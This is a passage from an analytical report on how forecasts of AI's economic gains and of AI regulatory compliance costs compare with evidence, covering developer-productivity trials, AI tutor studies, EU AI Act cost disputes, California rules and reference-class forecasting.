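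Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what GDP would have been without the data-centre buildout. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and the equipment inside them was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but he estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. He assumed that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, mainly computers, which don't count towards American GDP. In the model, the Federal Reserve also responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment.

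The boom in AI companies' shares made people richer, and they spent more. Including this extra spending brings Furman's estimate to about 0.6 percent, with unemployment 0.3 points lower. He stresses that this result comes from a single model. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at the ratings company S&P Global, put the effect at about 0.5 points in the second quarter of 2025, but they counted a broader set of spending, including research, and compared it with a different trend.

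All of these numbers measure the cost of producing AI, but the forecasts were about what people would gain from using it. An American-built data centre adds to GDP in the year it is built, even if nobody ends up needing it. Furman left productivity gains out of his simulation and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large". Spending on AI could total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, according to a projection in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That spending doesn't prove that the benefits will follow. The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that AI was probably a bubble and also likely to boost productivity significantly.

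### Developers who expected to be faster

A trial can test a forecast about AI within months, and software developers have been the most common subjects. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists several encouraging early results: with AI assistants, customer-support agents became 14 to 15 percent more productive, developers in field experiments produced 26 percent more, and developers in another trial finished a task 56 percent faster. In that last trial, participants wrote a small web server from scratch, and most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells the assistant they tested.

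METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran an experiment closer to ordinary work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each.

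| | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The economists' and machine-learning experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', even though both groups of experts had read a detailed description of the trial and most of the economists were academics with nothing to sell. The developers' estimate after the trial is more worrying for anyone who relies on surveys, because they had done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

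Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this result. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor, the main AI tool, before. The models dated from early 2025 and are now far behind the best ones.

A second trial began in August 2025 with better tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

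Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and their tasks took 18 percent less time with AI. The 47 new recruits saved 4 percent. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect, and METR thinks they are probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a saving of 12 percent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten most, compared with 6 percent overall. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, though they overestimated how much.

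METR has since stopped comparing AI with no AI in at least one experiment. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had the same job, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, and was randomly assigned an older or a newer Anthropic model. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot with a single task, but a gain of that size between two models from the same year suggests that any estimate from early 2025 is badly out of date.

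### Self-reports and company data

Surveys show much larger gains than trials do. When METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work, they typically said the tools had multiplied it by 1.4 to 2, and their speed by 3. The lowest answers came from METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what developers felt and what researchers measured.

AI companies have a commercial interest in large gains and hold the best data. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers produce at least twice as much, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but not necessarily eight times as much, because coding is only part of their job. Some of his colleagues disagree.

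METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's records. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove confidential material and took out most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. Readers therefore can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, though METR's word that it does is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone.

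Gains for individual developers may not become gains for the firm. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, followed 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change all grew several times faster.

Office assistants have a similar record. In a 2025 study commissioned by Microsoft, the consultancy Forrester estimated that a company would earn a 116 percent return over three years from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Forrester interviewed and surveyed customers, then modelled an imaginary company based on their answers. The British government gave the same product to 20,000 officials in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, around 6 percent of a working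 day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that the saved time had made staff more productive. Forrester's estimate and the 26-minute figure both depend on users' own estimates of the time they saved, which were wrong by 39 percentage points among the developers in METR's study.

### Three trials of AI tutors, and a fourth

Schools and universities have tested AI tutors with randomly chosen classes or students. The effects in this table are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

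| Trial | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classes | +0.26 after eight weeks |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | 18 middle schools over two years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Liu and colleagues, an American university | Courses taught by 30 instructors | −0.37 on final grades |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 university students | +0.23 on a test |

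The best result came from Google, which sells the tutor, but it should not be put down to sponsorship alone. For *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the researchers published their analysis plan in advance and hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and score the tests. They also reported that stronger students gained more, which doesn't help Google's case because the tutor would tend to widen gaps. Fischer, Rau and Rilke, who had no product to promote, found almost as large a gain in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025). The true effect in Google's study could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49, so the headline figure may shrink when Google publishes the other trials in the series.

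The trials also differed in how students used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned lessons around it, students worked in pairs, and classes averaged about 15 hours of use. In Tennessee, students could open the tutor with one click while practising maths on Khan Academy, a learning website. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in just 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains were about the same as Khan Academy produces without AI. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) also found low use of a reading tutor. Nearly half of the children who were meant to use it on their own never did, even though their schools had set aside time.

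*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course and found lower final grades where students had access to the tutor. One possible reason is that students let the AI do the work. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam taken without it. Students who used a version that only gave hints did not do worse.

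The Tennessee trial also shows how an interested party can choose a number from independent research. Oreopoulos and Low calculated an effect of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation, roughly twice their main estimate. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Khan, wrote of the larger figure, "That's the number I want to anchor on." He had predicted in 2023 that AI would transform education. According to Oreopoulos and Low, his organisation's leaders later conceded that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students.

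### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone who had argued from the first score that AI couldn't do most remote work would have needed to revise that view within about a year.

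In 2023, McKinsey's midpoint estimate was that half of today's work activities would be automated by 2045, roughly a decade earlier than it had previously estimated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Some of AI's benefits have already arrived without showing up in GDP. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An extra day's warning could save lives, but nobody buys it, so it adds almost nothing to GDP directly. Carollo and colleagues give another example, OpenAI's resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move. Even if this proves very valuable,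 it will add to GDP only after somebody builds something with it.

### Why capability, adoption and income move at different speeds

A company can release a better model to millions of people in a day, but its customers then have to change how they work. A hospital that buys an AI assistant still needs to check its output, protect patients' data and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Within a year of its forecast, Goldman Sachs reported that investment had boomed but firms' use of AI in regular production lagged behind. With health records, too, purchases came years before the reorganised routines that were supposed to save money.

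Speeding up one task also leaves the others as slow as before. Suppose a developer spends 40 percent of the week writing code, 20 percent reviewing other people's code, and 40 percent on meetings, planning and everything else. If AI makes writing code, the task it does best, five times as fast, that work takes 8 percent of the old week instead of 40, and the whole job takes 68 percent as long. If the extra code then makes reviewing take 50 percent longer, the job takes 78 percent as long, a saving of 22 percent.

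The saving shrinks again at the national level. If workers who earn a tenth of all wages finish their jobs in 22 percent less time, they can produce about 28 percent more per hour, which raises national productivity by about 3 percent. If adoption is gradual and takes ten years, that adds 0.3 points a year, about the size of the bureau's revision between November and December. The measured gain may be smaller still if the price of code falls because it is easier to produce, though customers would benefit from the lower price.

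AI could still have a large economic effect later. The bottlenecks would matter less if AI could also do the reviewing and planning, and the rise in the Remote Labor Index, which scores whole projects, suggests that it increasingly can. Today's statistics reflect tools that firms adopted a year or two ago. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmark scores will therefore tend to predict economic gains too early, while those extrapolated from productivity statistics may miss a sharp acceleration. Goldman's prediction that the effect will become measurable in 2027 will be the first of the forecasts to be properly tested, provided its economists say in advance what baseline they will use.

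## Predicted costs of AI safety and transparency rules

Lawmakers hear forecasts of AI's gains and competing forecasts of what regulating it would cost. The cost forecasts differ mainly in their estimates of how many firms or AI systems a rule covers, and less in the cost of each one. In the dispute over the EU's AI Act, two forecasts that started from the same cost per system differed by a factor of 13.

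### One study, two totals

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. Before proposing it, the European Commission hired the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies to estimate the cost. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) used a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement would create and priced them with the German statistical office's standard tables of working time.

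| Requirement | Yearly cost per system |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

In July 2021, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) advised readers to look up the board members of such think tanks before believing their reports.

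*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a reply by the study's team, says Mueller probably multiplied the 17 percent by the team's highest forecast of all European spending on AI. The team's highest yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, which supports this explanation. The same tables give very different totals under other assumptions.

| Systems covered | Credit for what firms already do | Market forecast | Total, 2021 to 2025 |
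|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | High | €31.3 billion |
| All | Yes | High | €24.2 billion |
| 10 percent | Yes | High | €2.4 billion |
| 10 percent, with certification costs added | Yes | High | €4.4 billion |
| 10 percent | Yes | Low | €1.0 billion |

Giving firms credit for existing practice lowers the total by less than a quarter, while counting only high-risk systems lowers it by 90%. Mueller acknowledged to a reporter that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

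Nobody knew what share of AI systems the Act would cover. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent, and Renda and colleagues admitted that the share depended on a definition lawmakers hadn't settled. Mueller pointed out that the sectors the Act names, such as education, finance and health, make up about 35 percent of the economy. CEPS objected that the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets in, but not a timetabling program. Even if 35 percent were right, the total cost would be between €8.5 billion and €11 billion, about a third of what Mueller published. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021), a later paper, makes a better argument, that the draft defined AI broadly enough to include a lot of ordinary software, which would increase the number of systems that count as AI.

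The credit for existing practice is also a guess. Renda and colleagues assumed that the IT industry already did half of what the Act would require, and that other industries did less but would mostly catch up by 2025. The Commission told Tech Monitor that firms had to make their systems accurate anyway to sell them, and Mueller replied that this "undermines the need for the law". He was right that work firms would do anyway is neither a cost nor a benefit of the law. But the law could still be worth having for its effect on careless firms, which would pay the full 17 percent.

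### Up to €400,000 for a small business

Mueller also forecast that a small business with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. Most of that is for a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for how a firm develops and checks its products. CEPS replied that it had instead estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the procedures and have them checked, and €71,400 a year to maintain them. This was a little unfair, because the original study adds these up to as much as €401,450.

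The €401,450 figure is for a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system. Mueller defined a small business as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, and the study's highest figure for a firm of 50 is €319,000. His press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also applied the €401,450 figure to firms that deploy a high-risk system, although the duty falls only on firms that provide one. Commission staff left the cost of a quality management system out of the official assessment because they believed most AI developers already had such procedures.

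The following year Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the expense would cut a typical small firm's profits by 40 percent, assuming €10 million in turnover and a 10 percent margin. That is correct for the first year, but from the second year on, the €71,400 would take about 7 percent of profits. All these figures are based on what one specialist at Philips said it costs to certify a medical device. Six of the 11 people who gave feedback at a workshop thought his numbers were the most realistic.

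### Reasons to doubt the cost per system

The Commission's team may have counted systems more sensibly than Mueller did, but their cost per system still looks low. They assumed staff cost €32 an hour, which most of the experts at the workshop said was too little for AI specialists. They left out outside lawyers and consultants, and the income a firm loses while it waits for a certificate. They put testing at €10,000 after finding examples from €100 to €1 million, and the experts declined to endorse the figure. The private bodies that would certify systems couldn't estimate their fees without knowing what they would have to test. Audits of internal controls at American companies went over budget for much the same reason.

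The size of the market is also uncertain. Renda and colleagues' high forecast put European AI investment at €32 billion in 2023. The OECD later estimated it at €257 billion for that year, but 41 percent of that was for skills and 37 percent for data and equipment. Research and development alone came to about €33 billion, which is close to the forecast.

None of these forecasts can yet be compared with actual costs. Renda and colleagues assumed that the Act would apply from 2022, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into other products. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) gives these dates in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* and still quotes a cost of about €29,300 per system. The rules Mueller was pricing therefore cost close to nothing by 2025, apart from whatever firms spent on preparing. His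 forecast can't be judged against that figure, because the rules had not taken effect.

The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* quotes DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, which puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. That is also the 2021 study's high estimate for the whole world in 2025. Its estimate for the EU that year was €0.7 billion. The match may be a coincidence, but it is worth asking the association whether it used the global estimate.

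### What loosening the rules would save

The EU postponed the rules through its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved the AI part in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Member states approved it later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission proposed the package and had forecast its savings, so its forecasts are sponsored, as Mueller's was.

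The European Commission (2025) publicly announced savings of up to €5 billion, but its supporting documents put them at up to €6.06 billion by 2029, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). Eunews (2025) reports that at least €225 million a year would come from lighter AI Act duties for smaller firms, such as simpler technical documents.

The €225 million saving is almost a third of €726 million, the 2021 study's high estimate of what the requirements would cost the whole EU in 2025. The Commission wanted the Act to look affordable in 2021 and the amendments to look valuable in 2025. Faster market growth than the study expected, or a higher cost per system, could reconcile the two figures, but either would mean that the 2021 forecast was too low. Firms hadn't yet started to comply with the high-risk rules, so the saving is the difference between two forecasts. Nobody will be able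 to check it, because one of those forecasts is for a version of the law that will never apply.

The Commission also advertised a much larger benefit, €150 billion a year, from European Business Wallets, a digital tool for signing and exchanging official documents. According to its question-and-answer page, this assumes that every company in the EU will use one. Like RAND's $81 billion estimate for American health records, this figure is a potential benefit presented as a prediction.

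Critics on both sides of the debate over regulation doubt the omnibus's predicted savings. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin research institute that worries about weaker rights, calls the estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). If she is right, most of what firms save will come from the delay, which only postpones their costs.

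### California's automated-decision rules

California has the most detailed official estimate for an American AI rule. Under regulations that build on its privacy law, a business that uses automated systems for significant decisions about people, such as lending or hiring, must tell them beforehand and let them opt out. Rinehart (2025) goes through the state's calculation in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The state's economists assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to make the changes. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. They expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much.

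The privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, but the economists didn't know how many of them used automated systems for significant decisions. They calculated the cost for 25, 50 and 100 percent of the businesses and averaged the three, which is equivalent to assuming 58 percent coverage. They offered no evidence for that figure. Here is how the first-year total changes with coverage, using the midpoint of the cost range for each business.

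| Share of businesses covered | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | $143 million |
| 25% | $358 million |
| 50% | $715 million |
| 58%, the official average | $835 million |
| 100% | $1.43 billion |

The regulator narrowed the rules before finalizing them in 2025, which changes the total by changing the figures in the first column. If the final rules covered a tenth of the businesses, the total would fall to about a sixth of the original estimate, but each business still covered would face the same hours of work.

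Rinehart prefers to assume that every business will have to comply, and he gives ten-year totals. For the automated-decision rule, he puts the official estimate at $18 billion to $28 billion, after discounting future costs by 2 percent a year. But his inputs are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each of the next nine, which total only $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion with the same discounting. His total for the state's separate rule on risk assessments, $4 billion to $7 billion, is also about ten times too high, so he probably misplaced a decimal point once and carried the error through. The mistake favours his side of the argument, but it looks accidental, since he prints the inputs that readers need to find it.

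His point about wages is fairer. A small business may have no programmers or lawyers and would then have to hire a contractor. At the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity consultants, a risk assessment would cost $17,760 instead of the official estimate of $6,768.

### Asking a chatbot what a law will cost

Rinehart distrusts official estimates of paperwork, so he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and asked each how many hours complying with a rule would take. The third rule in the table is a Biden-era federal proposal that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

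| Rule | | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | First year | 120 hours | 400 to 580 | 90 to 250 |
| | Later years | 18 to 36 | 150 to 240 | 40 to 150 |
| California automated decisions | First year | 240 to 360 | 450 to 730 | 80 to 300 |
| | Later years | 36 to 108 | Well above the official figure | 40 to 150 |
| Federal reporting by AI developers | First year | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

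He concluded that governments systematically underestimate these costs. The table's first-year figures don't support that, because ChatGPT's range for automated decisions lies mostly below the official one, and the chatbots' estimates differ from one another as much as they differ from the state's. The chatbots also rely on text about compliance rather than experience of it, and much of that text probably comes from consultants who sell compliance services or from groups that want fewer rules.

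The case is stronger for later years, when all three expected more work than the state did. The Sarbanes-Oxley audits support their view, since costs fell much more slowly after the first year than the SEC had assumed. California's assumption that costs will fall by 70 to 85 percent has the same weakness.

Another problem with the official figure for the federal rule, 333 hours a year per company, is that it is a minimum. The Commerce Department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies, and the figure comes from dividing by 15. With five companies, each would need 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's answer. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The highest figure in circulation came from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who suggested $570,000 to $815,500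 a year per company. At 333 hours, that would be at least $1,700 an hour.

In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (September 2025), Rinehart applied the method to a whole bill, AB 1018, which would require impact assessments, notices, appeals and eventually outside audits for automated systems that help make important decisions about people. He asked four chatbots to estimate hours and wages. Most of the results fell between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, and the full range was $620,000 to $8.3 million. The top figure is hard to reconcile with the highest first-year cost he reports, $132,000. Even at double that rate, ten years would cost about $2.6 million, so a decimal point may be misplaced here as well.

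The economy-wide totals are much weaker. Rinehart had the chatbots list the kinds of business the bill would regulate, and Gemini named 19 and Claude 92. He then matched each kind to the nearest category in the state's business statistics, which is often much broader, and counted every firm in it. Even when he assumed that only 5 percent of firms would comply, the totals ran from billions of dollars to the low trillions. At $2 million to $6 million per firm, a trillion dollars would require 170,000 to 500,000 firms, three to ten times as many as the privacy law covers. Rinehart himself says the totals are certain to be too high, but they appear near the top of an article that calls the bill's price "staggering".

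The bill's text makes it hard to estimate how many firms it would cover. The State Water Board warned that the definition of an automated decision system could include Excel workbooks. State agencies are also regulated parties here, and they forecast their own costs. The University of California's hospitals expected to spend $42 million at first and $24 million a year after that.

### Laws for the largest developers

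Laws aimed at "frontier" developers, the few companies that build the most powerful models, avoid most of the counting problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, explain that this threshold corresponded to a training cost of about $100 million in 2023, so any company that reached it could afford some paperwork. But the price of computing keeps falling, so a fixed threshold will reach smaller companies over time. For this reason, an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets its main threshold at $500 million in annual company revenue.

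Rinehart also asked chatbots about the RAISE Act in June 2025, before the governor signed it. They estimated that it would require 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work per developer in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $150 to $250 an hour, the blended rate that Gemini used for AB 1018, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $700,000. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the higher figure is 0.14 percent of revenue. If 15 developers each paid that much, the industry would spend about $10.5 million, roughly 1 percent of the official first-year estimate for California's automated-decision rules.

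Even if the chatbots' estimates were ten times too low, direct compliance would be a small expense for these companies. The estimates will be hard to check, because SB 53 makes developers publish their safety frameworks but not what the frameworks cost. Developers would also do much of their safety testing without the law, so a developer could truthfully attribute nearly all of its safety budget to SB 53, or almost none.

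Costs are most likely to differ from forecasts in Illinois. Its law, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. There is no settled standard for how much testing of a frontier model is enough. The first auditors of internal controls were in a similar position in 2004, and they protected themselves by asking for more testing.

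### One national law instead of fifty

Many technology companies and business groups want Congress to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Forecasts of what these laws would cost if they spread are an important part of their argument. For example, the Chamber of Commerce estimated that extending Colorado's law to the whole country would eliminate 713,000 jobs.

The Colorado analysts who supplied the Chamber's method assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries. California's official estimates of compliance hours allow a rough comparison, because the two states' rules share some duties. Based on those hours, a risk assessment and the automated-decision changes would together cost a business up to about $40,000 in the first year. That is 1 percent of costs for a business that spends $4 million a year, and 0.04 percent for one that spends $100 million. If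 the work took five times the official hours, the cost would be 1 percent for a business that spends $20 million.

O'Keefe and Frazier also cite research finding that the average American firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on all the tasks that regulation creates. In a firm where wages are half of total costs, that is 0.67 percent of the total. The 1 percent assumption therefore implies that Colorado's law alone would have cost more than the staff time for every existing rule. The 1.34 percent leaves out equipment and outside fees, but 1 percent still doesn't look like the minimal burden the analysts described.

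Pre-emption would also save less than the sum of the state laws' costs, because a developer that has written a safety framework for California can mostly reuse it in New York. A fair forecast of the savings would count only the extra work each additional state creates, and would subtract the cost of any national law that replaced the state ones.

### Delay and lost investment

If direct costs for frontier developers are small, any serious economic argument against regulating them must rest on indirect costs, such as products that arrive late or never. Forecasters mostly leave these out. ITIF (2021) states that Mueller's €31 billion estimate excludes deterred investment, slower adoption and the emigration of entrepreneurs. Mueller also claims that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent, which would be plausible if every system became 17 percent more expensive. But if the Act covers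 one system in ten, the average increase is 1.7 percent.

An estimate of compliance costs can fall as a rule's indirect harm grows. Renda and colleagues note that the total cost of compliance would fall if small firms avoided making high-risk systems altogether, as some told them they might. The GDPR may have had a similar effect. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that attributes the exit of about a third of the apps in Google's store to the regulation.

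The cost of a delay depends on whether the income is lost or only postponed. Suppose a system would earn €1 million a year and has to wait three months for a certificate. If a rival takes the customers, or the system becomes obsolete on the same date despite its late start, the developer loses €250,000, more than eight times the study's yearly compliance cost. If the system earns the same money three months later, the developer loses only the interest. Most arguments about delay rest on the first case. That is often reasonable in AI, where a model can be out of date within months, but the effect of a rule that delays every competitor equally is closer to the second.

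In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. No law required the delay, but it is a case to watch because it is the kind opponents of safety rules predict and has a known start date.

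The pause may cost Anthropic less than six weeks of revenue from the new model, because smaller-scale research is continuing, which may recover some of the time, and computers reserved for the training run can do other work. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI will advance, estimated in December that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are right, the delay itself also has a much smaller safety benefit than its six-week length suggests, although better security could be worth more than the extra time. Measuring the commercial cost requires knowing when the model would otherwise have come out, and only Anthropic has a good idea of that. The company could gain from exaggerating the cost, to look responsible, or from understating it, to persuade rivals to pause too.

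### Will AI do the paperwork?

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make complying with AI rules much cheaper. They write for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, and say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. They expect AI agents to test other models for dangerous abilities, look for security flaws, watch for incidents, write transparency reports, train employees and correspond with regulators. Another lawyer, Paul Ohm, has predicted that compliance costs will fall close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain because, for example, an agent that works on a computer can't guard a data centre, and some methods of making models behave well need a lot of human judgement.

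The EU study's figures suggest how much of the cost might remain if AI did most of the compliance work. Human oversight accounts for €7,764 of the €29,277 per system, and AI can't replace a person where a rule requires human supervision. If AI cut the other four costs by 80 percent, the total would fall by 59 percent, to about €12,000. The saving would also depend on the people who check the work. Auditors of internal controls spend extra time on each new automated system in its first year, and regulators may be at least as wary of a safety report that relies on one AI model to evaluate another.

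Regulators also have to decide what to do before AI compliance tools are good enough. O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI had cut the cost of complying below a level set in advance. This would protect small firms and spare lawmakers from guessing how quickly costs will fall. But someone would have to estimate the cost to decide whether the trigger had been met, and firms that wanted to postpone the rule would gain by reporting that the tools didn't work yet.

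## How to adjust a forecast for its source

A lawmaker who reads that an AI rule will cost $1,000 million has to decide on the rule years before anyone can count the cost. The lawmaker can correct the figure using the outcomes of earlier forecasts, which takes account of who produced it without discarding what they know. Governments already do this for roads and railways. A similar calculation works for interested parties, but it needs a track record that many of them don't have.

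### Reference-class forecasting

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that planners should start from the outcomes of similar projects instead of the details of their own. Flyvbjerg later applied the idea to transport, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, according to Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. Budzier, in *Challenges, Causes, Cures*, sets out three steps:

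1. Choose a group of similar past projects, the reference class.
2. Work out how far each project's forecast missed, and how widely the misses are spread.
3. Move the new forecast by the typical miss, and widen its range to match the spread.

The British Department for Transport hired the consultancy Oxford Global Projects to do the first two steps for thousands of projects around the world. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) reports the projects' cost overruns compared with the forecast at the final decision to build.

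| Type of project | Past projects | Median overrun | Average overrun | Overrun that 80% of projects stayed within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 30% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 22% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 20% | 28% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 44% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 42% | 50% |

Suppose planners expect a railway to cost £1 billion. Adding the median overrun gives £1.19 billion, and the railway has an even chance of staying within that budget. A government that wants an 80% chance would need to budget £1.6 billion. To compare costs with benefits, the consultants recommend adding the average overrun, which gives £1.3 billion. Railways also carried 25% fewer passengers than forecast on average. With both average adjustments, a railway forecast to deliver £2 of benefit for each £1 of cost would deliver about £1.15, if benefits fall in proportion to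 passengers.

Widening the class of past projects adds cases but makes them less alike. The consultants treat 20 past projects as the minimum. They pooled bridges with tunnels after finding no significant difference between them, but recommended a separate class for British roads.

In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favourable results. For example, corrected estimates for the Hangzhou Bay Bridge in China were closer to its final cost than the original ones. But a long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement, and Iceland's road agency was already forecasting well enough without the method. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad dams and some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

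### The Treasury's uplifts

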